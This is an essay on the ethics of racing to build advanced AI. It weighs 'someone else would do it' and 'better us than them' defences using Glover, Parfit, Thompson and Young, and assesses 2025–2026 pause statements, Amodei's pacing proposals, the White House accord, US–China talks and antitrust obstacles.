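Steps 1 to 3 are the replaceability argument, which would excuse almost anyone, careful or careless. Step 4 adds the "better us than them" defence. People tend to treat the two as one argument, but they conflict. Altman's laboratory can't be an improvement on Google's if its existence makes no difference. If it is an improvement, its founders' actions matter a great deal, and they are responsible for any harm they add as well as the good.

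Altman could have responded to his fear of Google by campaigning for rules that would bind it, instead of starting a laboratory. He promised in his email that the new laboratory would "aggressively support all regulation". Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* shows that a month later he was considering a public letter on regulation, but wanted to hold it back until the laboratory was under way, and that Musk agreed. This isn't proof of bad faith, because a letter from someone with a laboratory may carry more weight. But it means Altman planned to start competing before he had campaigned for regulation.

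### The scientist who says someone else will do it

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 essay, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (Glover, 2003, Polish translation). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. He agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover points out that somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer too, and few people would accept the excuse from them.

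Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he can't simply dismiss the excuse. As Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains, he accepts that an act which really makes no difference isn't wrong. He therefore grants step 3 and asks whether step 2 is true.

Sometimes people think they make no difference when they make a small one. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch. The bandits begin to have moral doubts, so the next week each of them instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans. Nobody could notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit believes he has harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that someone who contributes a hundredth of a harm has done that much harm rather than none.

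Some of the harm in an AI race could build up through small decisions, for example if every company cuts its testing by a few days whenever a rival launches something.

A common reply to the scientist is "What if everyone did that?" Glover thinks this is a poor reply because it requires people to ignore what others will actually do. A state in a nuclear standoff might disarm because the world would be better if every state did, and then be destroyed because the others kept their weapons. Critics therefore can't condemn an AI company just by pointing out that everyone would be safer if all AI companies stopped.

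Glover prefers to look for side effects that the scientist has left out. A scientist who refuses on principle may influence colleagues a little, and can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If the scientist took the job instead, the person who missed out would probably just grumble about the lack of posts. Small effects can also grow, as when a few people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too, and the currency collapses. But Glover admits that side effects don't always settle the matter, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be justified in taking the job.

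### Two gunmen

Other harms can't be divided into shares the way beans can. If one escaped superintelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe, and five laboratories are each about to build one, each laboratory can truthfully say that the other four would have caused the catastrophe anyway.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, discusses a simple case of this kind. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can say that the man would have died anyway. If we consider only the difference each gunman made, we must conclude that neither did wrong, which is absurd. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself.

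Critics of the AI industry might like to stop there, but Parfit changed his mind. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, says that the mistake was his own and that moral theory never needs to appeal to the effects of what people do together. It is enough to ask what each person had reason to believe about their own act. If neither gunman knew about the other, each was attempting murder, and that is what he deserves blame for. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because he made it likelier that the other would fire. (Philosophers were still arguing over Parfit's original claim years later, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), among other places.)

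On Parfit's later view, a company isn't guilty just because it belongs to an industry that is racing. Its critics have to show what effects its own decisions had, or what effects it had reason to expect. This test is fairer, but companies can still fail it. AI firms haven't agreed to race, but a chief executive who announces that the company will never pause gives every rival a reason not to pause either.

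### When staying out would change something

Altman said "almost definitely not" about whether anyone could stop AI, but he gave no view on how long AI would take without him. Suppose that a company could delay a dangerous system by four months by staying out, and that four more months of safety research would lower the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would save eight million lives on average. These numbers are invented. Parfit warns against rounding such small chances down to zero, and says a nuclear engineer shouldn't ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. The same calculation would be a reason to join if a careful company would lower the risk by a tenth of a point.

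Altman's email suggests that a substitute might have been slower. He thought he could get many of the "top ~50" people to work on the project, and a rival building the same laboratory afterwards would have had trouble finding another 50.

A new entrant can also make its competitors hurry. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* adds that DeepMind didn't seem to welcome OpenAI. Six years later, ChatGPT prompted Google to declare a "code red". If one company's entry brings everyone's work forward by a year, the defence that "it would have happened anyway" may be true, but it doesn't account for the work happening a year sooner.

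The excuse that someone else will build AGI anyway gets weaker as more companies use it, because each of them becomes the "someone else" in the others' excuses. Fear of what Google might do with AGI has helped produce four more companies trying to build it. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's wanted a more careful alternative to OpenAI. Two of OpenAI's founders also started new companies, Elon Musk with xAI in 2023 and Ilya Sutskever with Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

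Still, replaceability is sometimes a good excuse. In another of Parfit's examples, X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that will also kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks that Y should do it and that X is the real murderer. A company would be in Y's position if the disaster were already certain and its own work would save people who would otherwise die. In 2015 nobody was close to building AGI, so it is hard to see how anyone could have been certain of disaster.

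### Many hands

Even when a company clearly made a difference, it may be unclear who in it is responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole organization. He wanted to judge people individually, holding someone responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion.

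How much responsibility individuals bear for an outcome depends on how the outcome is described. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, illustrates this with the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Perhaps no individual caused the environmental damage to the Gulf of Mexico, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Thompson also criticizes the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for choosing not to blame individuals. Its report says that "information was not shared" without identifying who failed to share it. Similarly, although nobody caused "the AI race", somebody told OpenAI's staff to release a chatbot in two weeks.

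Thompson admits that even after this approach has given everyone their share of blame, the harm may still be far larger than anything those people did. He therefore proposes naming particular people in advance to watch for faults in how an organization works and get them fixed, so that everyone knows whom to blame if those people fail to do so. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that philosophers have been "too quick" to find gaps in individual responsibility.

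The political philosopher Iris Marion Young considered a shopper who buys a cheap T-shirt sewn in a sweatshop. The shopper has broken no rule and didn't lock the factory's fire exit, and refusing to buy the shirt wouldn't unlock it. Young thought that whoever locked the exit was to blame in the ordinary way. But under the "social connection model" she set out in 2006, everyone whose normal behaviour helps sustain an unjust system also shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is mostly about the future, and people can meet it only by acting with others.

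How much each person must do depends on four things. *Power* is how much influence they have over the system, and *privilege* is how much they gain from it, which usually means they can change without much hardship. *Interest* is their stake in changing the system, which victims also have, so Young expected them to take part too. *Collective ability* is whether they belong to a group that can already act together, such as a union or a body of shareholders.

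Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to Young's last book, objected that Young's account lets people off too lightly. If someone had a duty to help change things last year and did nothing, they are surely to blame for that now. The objection seems right, and it matters in AI because a company can keep putting off its support for regulation by promising it for next year.

### An executive, an engineer, an investor and a government

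The chief executive of a frontier firm does badly on both accounts. Thompson's test depends on cause, knowledge and compulsion. A chief executive who sets a release date helps to cause what follows, and can hardly plead ignorance if the company has paid forecasters to study the danger, as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-4. Losing customers isn't compulsion, though pressure can lessen a person's responsibility, according to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of student notes on the 1980 paper. Young would add that executives who can't safely slow down alone still have a duty to act, which they can meet by asking for a law that slows their rivals too. An executive who pays to defeat such a law has failed in this duty, even if everything the company says about competition is true.

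An engineer seems much easier to replace, and can usually do little about a launch date. But engineers have more collective ability than almost anyone. OpenAI's staff helped to bring Altman back in 2023 by threatening to resign, so they could presumably also insist on longer testing. On Young's account, an engineer who can't change anything alone should organize colleagues, and one with savings and job offers should risk more than one whose visa depends on the job.

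Some engineers will want to resign whatever the effect. Glover names this attitude after the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. The legal philosopher John Gardner asks how anyone could be implicated in a wrong without making any difference to it. Glover admires people like Solzhenitsyn but worries that, by refusing to take part in wrongdoing, they may leave other people worse off. If the only engineer who argues for more testing resigns, the company may release the model with less testing.

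The replaceability argument is nearly correct for a small investor. When someone sells a few shares in an AI company, another investor buys them and the company has the same money as before. The argument is much weaker for a backer like Microsoft, which put billions of dollars into OpenAI when few others could have. Investors also gain from the race (high privilege) and have little reason to want it slower (low interest). But shareholders can vote together, and big funds already employ staff to work on shareholder voting.

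A government can't excuse a failure to regulate its own companies by saying that somebody else will do it. If Congress doesn't require American laboratories to let in outside inspectors, China won't require it for them. "They'll do it anyway" is at best a reason not to stop development altogether, and even then a government can propose a joint halt, which no company can do on its behalf. Governments have the most power of the four and exist to act collectively, so they bear the most responsibility under Young's model. Under Thompson's approach, we would go further and name the officials who rejected a safety rule.

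### "Better us than them"

According to Wikisum's summary, Thompson considers "someone else would have done it" a weak excuse but sometimes accepts "someone else would have done worse." The example, an extreme one, is Kurt Gerstein, an SS officer who stayed in his post to keep out someone who would do more harm. Gerstein also risked his life in 1942 by telling a Swedish diplomat about the gas chambers, which makes his explanation for staying easier to believe.

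Nobody in AI is in a position like Gerstein's, but the form of the defence is sound. If a company's presence at the frontier really makes a catastrophe less likely, it may be right to stay, and leaving just to feel innocent would be wrong. This is Anthropic's best argument, and dismissing it as hypocrisy doesn't answer it.

Glover's weapons scientist takes the job and does as little as he can without losing it, so that the research goes more slowly than it would under a keener rival. A frontier firm can't copy him, because it has influence only if it is good at building the technology it fears. Glover warns that even the scientist may be fooling himself, since someone who keeps up a pretence at work finds it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

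OpenAI's founders noticed a problem of this sort within about two years. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote a letter to Musk and Altman, which Internal Tech Emails also reprints. They said OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", but the company structure they were negotiating could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They told Altman they hadn't been able to trust his judgement fully, and admitted that hopes of a financial return had been driving their own decisions. They deserve credit for writing the letter, but they were supposed to be safer than Google and weren't sure that they were.

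So the defence needs evidence, and most of it has to come from outside the company:

- Who would have taken its place? "A less careful rival" is too vague. If the likely replacement tests its models about as well, the company adds little.
- How much has it sped up everyone else? This is the hardest to measure and the easiest to leave out.
- Which safety practices have rivals copied from it, and would they have adopted them anyway?
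- What does it do when safety would cost it the lead? A company that has never lost anything by being careful hasn't yet shown that it would accept the loss.
- What would make it leave? If no discovery could persuade a company that it was doing more harm than good, its staying tells outsiders nothing about the good it does.

Anthropic can point to some evidence on several of these, including the weeks when it kept Mythos from the public. But it hasn't shown that the good it does outweighs its effect on the pace of the field, so for now the defence is plausible but unproven.

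A company can be under real competitive pressure and still be responsible for what it chooses to do. Suppose a delivery company pays its drivers by the parcel and gives them routes that are almost impossible to finish within the speed limit. A driver who speeds is under pressure but still chooses to speed. A court can punish both the driver and the company, and neither is excused by the other's guilt. Likewise, showing that OpenAI could have waited in November 2022 doesn't show that waiting would have done the company little harm, and even serious harm wouldn't prove that it had no choice.

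## Does calling AI competition a collective-action trap help or hinder agreement?

An executive who blames competition for the company's pace may be making an excuse, but may also be asking for help. Saying "we can't stop alone" can end a conversation about slowing down or start one, depending on what the speaker says next. People who call AI competition a collective-action trap hope the phrase will start that conversation. Since October 2025, scientists, AI company employees, chief executives and the American and Chinese presidents have all taken up the subject, so there is now some evidence of whether the phrase has that effect.

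### Why people name the trap

The most influential statement of the idea is "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. In the Bible, Moloch is a god to whom parents sacrificed their children. Alexander uses the name for any competition in which people give up something they value to keep up with rivals who have already given it up, until everyone has lost it and nobody is ahead.

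One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm could earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so if all thousand pollute, nobody makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farmer runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own waste, so he earns $999 while the others drop to $699. He gains the same $299 no matter how many others have switched theirs off.

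Seeing this as a trap helps the farmers understand that they would all rather have the filters, even though a newcomer who looked at the filthy lake might conclude that nobody there cared about clean water. It also gives them less reason to hate one another, since the man who switched off his filter may be no greedier than the rest. And they can see that a $300 fine would persuade many people to give up $299 a month, while a lecture would persuade few.

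In AI, the equivalents of the fine are common rules, inspection and promises to hold back if others do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty of this kind. Anyone who thought a few reckless people had caused the race would try to replace them instead.

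Alexander himself doubted that people could keep coordinating against such pressures forever. He hoped instead that someone would build a superintelligence that shared human values and was powerful enough to end those pressures. A reader who accepts his diagnosis could therefore conclude that the AI race is the one race worth winning, which is awkward for anyone who cites Moloch as a reason to slow down.

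### Prisoners who can leave the cell

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, warned against taking such models too literally. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied how people share fisheries, pastures and groundwater. The prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma can't change their situation, because they are in jail and a prosecutor sets the terms. Theorists hold those terms fixed so they can do the mathematics. Ostrom complained that policymakers then assumed real fishermen were just as helpless, and that only an outside authority could rescue them.

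Many of the people she studied had solved their collective-action problems themselves. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best places to fish. Over about a decade, they developed a system of listing the sites and drawing lots for them each September. Each boat moved one site east every day until January, then one site west every day until May, so everyone had a turn at the good sites. Cheats were easy to catch because the fisher whose turn it was would find them at the site.

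Another of her cases looks more like a treaty. In the 1940s and 1950s, cities and companies near Los Angeles were pumping so much groundwater that seawater was seeping into their wells. They negotiated cuts that would take effect only once the holders of 80 percent of the water rights had signed, so a pumper could sign without fear of being the only one to cut back. The city of Hawthorne held out, and the courts eventually made it comply. An official measured what each party pumped and published the figures.

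Ostrom found that groups are more likely to change their rules if most members expect to be harmed without the change, would be affected by it in similar ways, and care about the future. It also helps if members trust one another, enforcement takes few resources, and the group is small and stable.

Frontier AI companies are a small group, and their leaders know one another well. Most of the other conditions for agreement are met less fully. Some American officials don't believe in the danger, and inspection is hard. A limit would affect companies that are ahead differently from those that are behind. A developer who expects the winner to dominate permanently has little reason to care about rivals' goodwill afterwards.

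Ostrom also limited her study to small groups, each within one country, that shared renewable resources. She left out cases where users could seriously harm outsiders or form a cartel to raise prices, and AI companies could do both. So her work is good evidence that people in a trap can sometimes change its rules, but it doesn't show that AI companies would write good rules if left to themselves.

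### Can the label do harm?

The name of a game can affect how people play it. For a 2004 paper, "The Name of the Game", Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had American students play a prisoner's dilemma for small sums of money. They told some students it was the "Wall Street Game" and others it was the "Community Game". The rules and payoffs were the same, but roughly a third of the Wall Street group cooperated in the first round, compared with about two thirds of the Community group.

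This supports the worry that people who keep hearing they are in a dilemma will start to think cooperation is foolish. But neither group of students heard the word "trap". That word might make people more cooperative than "Wall Street" did, because it implies that their rivals are stuck too, but nobody seems to have tested this on people who build AI.

Talking about the problem probably matters more than what people call it. In the early 1990s, Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner ran laboratory games in which groups shared a resource and all faced the same temptation to overuse it. Groups whose members couldn't communicate earned about a fifth of what was possible, while groups that could talk and chose their own system of fines earned about 90 percent.

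Calling something a trap can also give people an excuse. A fish farmer who says "I can't afford a filter unless everyone has one" is telling the truth, but if he also pays a lobbyist to stop the council from requiring filters, he is helping to keep himself in the trap. His explanation was fair until he hired the lobbyist, so how he responds to a proposed rule is much better evidence of whether he is using it as an excuse than the explanation itself.

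### Three statements and a letter

Public appeals to slow down together began before the current round. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. According to Roussel and colleagues, more than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. No leading laboratory announced such a pause, and Musk started xAI the same year. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that said the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but didn't commit them to anything.

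The Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, was more demanding. Its signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's polling found that 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

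The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded to the Statement by arguing that a moratorium in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China", citing Alibaba's plan for superintelligence and its $53 billion investment. But the signers had asked for a prohibition, not for America to stop alone. Alibaba had also announced its investment eight months before the Statement, so the investment can't show how a Chinese company would respond to an offer to stop.

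More than a year later, neither America nor China has adopted the prohibition. The Statement showed that a ban was popular, but few of its best-known signers had a frontier model to hold back.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" when it appeared on 28 July 2026, and Willison gives a later count of 1,324. One signer, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

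The letter illustrates what naming a collective-action trap can achieve. An OpenAI engineer who wanted to slow down could now see that hundreds of people at rival companies felt the same way, and so could their employers. But the signers asked for less than the headlines suggested. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but left open when anyone would use those tools.

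OpenAI endorsed it in similarly open terms. In a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. Developing the tools first makes sense, since nobody can check an agreement without them. But a company could support this work for years without ever slowing down.

### Amodei's plan and its critics

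Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, proposing that companies let in outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that America work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Karpf noted that week that Altman and Musk had responded favourably. *AI leaders beg*, a December article in Axios, lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as another supporter.

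In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei set out five elements for a law on frontier AI:

- companies would have to assess the risks of their models
- outsiders would test the models and audit the companies
- evaluators would work inside each company
- speed limits would prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves
- the government would help to set the pace of the frontier as a whole

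The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one.

Amodei still opposes a general pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. Only the first reason is about a trap, and it would disappear if China stopped too. The other two would remain even if every rival agreed to stop, so although Amodei describes competitive pressure as real and dangerous, it isn't his only reason for carrying on.

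David Sacks, who still advises Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, a term that usually means an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, had a similar worry about the September proposals but reached the opposite conclusion to Sacks. He thinks Trump is a fool to say that AI needs no regulation, and that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design the rules.

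The charge is partly right. If two laboratories are three months apart and both must wait 60 days, the leader stays three months ahead and the other loses the chance to catch up by hurrying. A market leader could like that arrangement for selfish reasons. But Amodei's speed limit would also hurt the leader by slowing the AI-assisted research that might turn a small lead into a large one. Whether the law would protect Anthropic therefore depends on details like which companies it covers and who decides that a model is "much stronger".

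Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, while evaluators whom a company invites in have no such power behind them. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, even though a delay didn't require anyone else's agreement.

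This is a good criticism of a company that describes itself as trapped. When a few firms say that competition is forcing them to take risks, people can easily start treating them as victims, and then as the natural choice to negotiate a way out. The people those firms might harm have at least as much at stake, and most of them had no part in negotiating the first agreement.

### The White House accord

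On 29 September 2026, Trump met the leaders of the American AI industry at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page "Accord on Super Intelligence", which Trump called "morally binding" and compared to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the signers promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the accord is voluntary.

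The accord came two months after the employees' letter and about two weeks after Amodei's first essay. The letter and essay may have helped bring it about, though Basu presents it mainly as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. The companies didn't get what the signers had asked for. The accord covers how companies check themselves, and by Basu's account its basic terms were to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

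It also shows how easily people can agree on a document but not on its purpose. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, and he seemed to treat that as enough. The signers left room for future laws, so either of them could turn out to be right.

Anthropic had already committed to letting in evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and the evaluators have since begun work. The accord then included a similar request to the other signers. Anthropic's example may have influenced them, but letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, so it is weak evidence of whether rivals would copy a pause.

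### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The trap argument does not appear to be a complete barrier to agreement, since the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI repeatedly in 2026. After their May meeting in Beijing, Trump said that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), which comes from a think tank that supports him.

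In September the two governments set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due by November. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump had begun using "Super Intelligence" as a new name for all AI, so the title doesn't show that the two sides agreed to discuss the danger that worried the signers of the 2025 Statement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, and the Chinese one uses only the term "AI".

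When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said America opposed global regulation of AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that the two leaders nevertheless agreed to set "minimum guardrails", and that Trump said he had talked about superintelligence but did not explain what it meant. Washington had tightened its controls on AI chips just before the meeting.

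The clearest result was the shared view that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which Scott Bessent announced the next day, according to AsiaOne. This seems to cover much more than the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" is loose enough to include an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets.

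These agreements are real, but they address the easier part of the problem. Neither side wants a computer to start a war by accident, and a telephone line would not slow either side down. Governments often begin with easier issues. A consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) said the two sides might choose something easy, such as farm trade, because early results build trust for harder subjects. An incident channel could build trust on AI in the same way if both sides use it honestly. So far, though, nothing the two governments have announced would slow either country's AI development.

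### Why haven't they arranged it?

In April 2026, before most of this happened, Grace (2026) asked in *An easy coordination problem?* what exactly was stopping Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei from agreeing to pause. All four say that AI is very dangerous, and all four appear to be giving in to a race. They are also rich, clever and well connected, and one was in a team that won a world championship in Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. Grace asked whether a mutual pause would really not happen if they decided they wanted one. Grace also asked whether none of them could contact China's leader, and whether he has nothing to gain or they have nothing he wants.

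Grace's question is useful because answering it requires naming particular obstacles, not just saying that coordination is hard. Some are easy to find. The four men don't control Meta or the Chinese laboratories, their investors may rebel, and checking an agreement would be difficult. But it isn't clear that they have tried everything they could. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, so access to China's leader can't have been the main difficulty for the US government.

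Another possible answer is that the leaders of the race don't want to pause. Grace's own wording leaves this open, since it begins with *if they decided they wanted to*. Amodei says he doesn't want a general pause, and OpenAI says only that pacing may become necessary one day. If most of the leaders would turn down a pause that bound everyone, the obstacle is disagreement about the danger or the benefits, and calling it a coordination problem is misleading.

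Grace's post also gives the executives a role that Karpf would rather they didn't have. Nobody elected them to arrange a pause, and they might arrange one that suited themselves. But their power is still a reason to ask why they haven't at least used it to press governments harder.

### How much of an obstacle is antitrust law?

Executives can cite competition law as one obstacle to agreement. The Sherman Act forbids American competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that agree to delay their products are restricting supply. Executives can go to prison for the worst offences. Customers can also sue for three times their losses, so a friendly administration couldn't remove all the risk.

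Saying that the agreement is for safety may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had banned engineers from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering could kill people. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and in effect told the engineers to take it to Congress.

There is good reason for such suspicion. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that would reduce exhaust pollution. The carmakers had presented their arrangement as cooperation on cleaner air. The case ended in a settlement that barred them from such agreements.

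Even a public offer, such as a chief executive announcing "we will delay our next model if Google does", could cause legal trouble, so the executive would want to consult a lawyer first. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, for what it considered an invitation to collude. The company's chief executive had used a call with investors to outline how it would raise prices if its main rival did too.

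But the law leaves a good deal open:

- *Acting alone.* Any company may delay its own model, as Anthropic did in November.
- *Lobbying together.* Supreme Court decisions from the 1960s protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The employees' letter was a request of this kind.
- *Asking permission.* A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. In April 2020 the department cleared medical suppliers to work together on pandemic supplies within days.
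- *Obeying a law.* If Congress requires every company to wait 60 days, the companies need no agreement with each other.

Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to the private deal that Grace seems to imagine, but it is a poor reason for executives not to support a law. It also doesn't explain why the American government hasn't offered China a pause. A company that blames antitrust law could show it is sincere by asking for an exemption and publishing the plan the exemption would cover.

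### What would you do if the others agreed?

Someone who calls AI competition a trap may be asking for help or making an excuse. One way to tell is to ask what they would do if everyone else agreed to hold back. Someone who is trapped should have an answer, because they are claiming that competition keeps them from doing something they would otherwise do.

| Speaker | What they say they would do or accept |
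|---|---|
| Signers of the 2025 Statement | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Signers of "Pacing the Frontier" | Have governments develop the tools for a slowdown |
| OpenAI, endorsing that letter | Help to develop those tools, in case the world needs to pace AI one day |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Accept audits, evaluators and legal speed limits, but not a general pause |
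| Bessent, September 2026 | No answer in his remark that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause" |
| Trump, November 2026 | Keep humans involved in military decisions, but reject global regulation |
| Xi, November 2026 | Coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control |

Amodei's answer is the most specific from anyone who runs a frontier company. It also shows where he disagrees with people who want to stop, so they now know that they have to change his mind about the danger as well as solve the problem of China. Bessent's remark is much less informative, because nobody could tell from it whether America would accept a Chinese offer to pause. Trump's rejection of global rules suggests that America might not.

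The test isn't perfect. A speaker can set a condition that will never be met, such as every laboratory on earth stopping at once. A speaker in a prisoner's dilemma can also promise to stop and then cheat. A government may have honest reasons to keep its terms private before a negotiation. Silence is therefore weaker evidence against a diplomat than against a company that has been asking for rules for years.

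A better answer would therefore name rivals who could realistically agree and a way for outsiders to check compliance. The Los Angeles pumpers did this with their 80 percent rule. An AI company could similarly tell Congress that it will stop training larger models for six months once four named competitors are under the same obligation and inspectors have access to all of their data centres. The public would then know if any competitor refused, and the company would have to stop if they all accepted.
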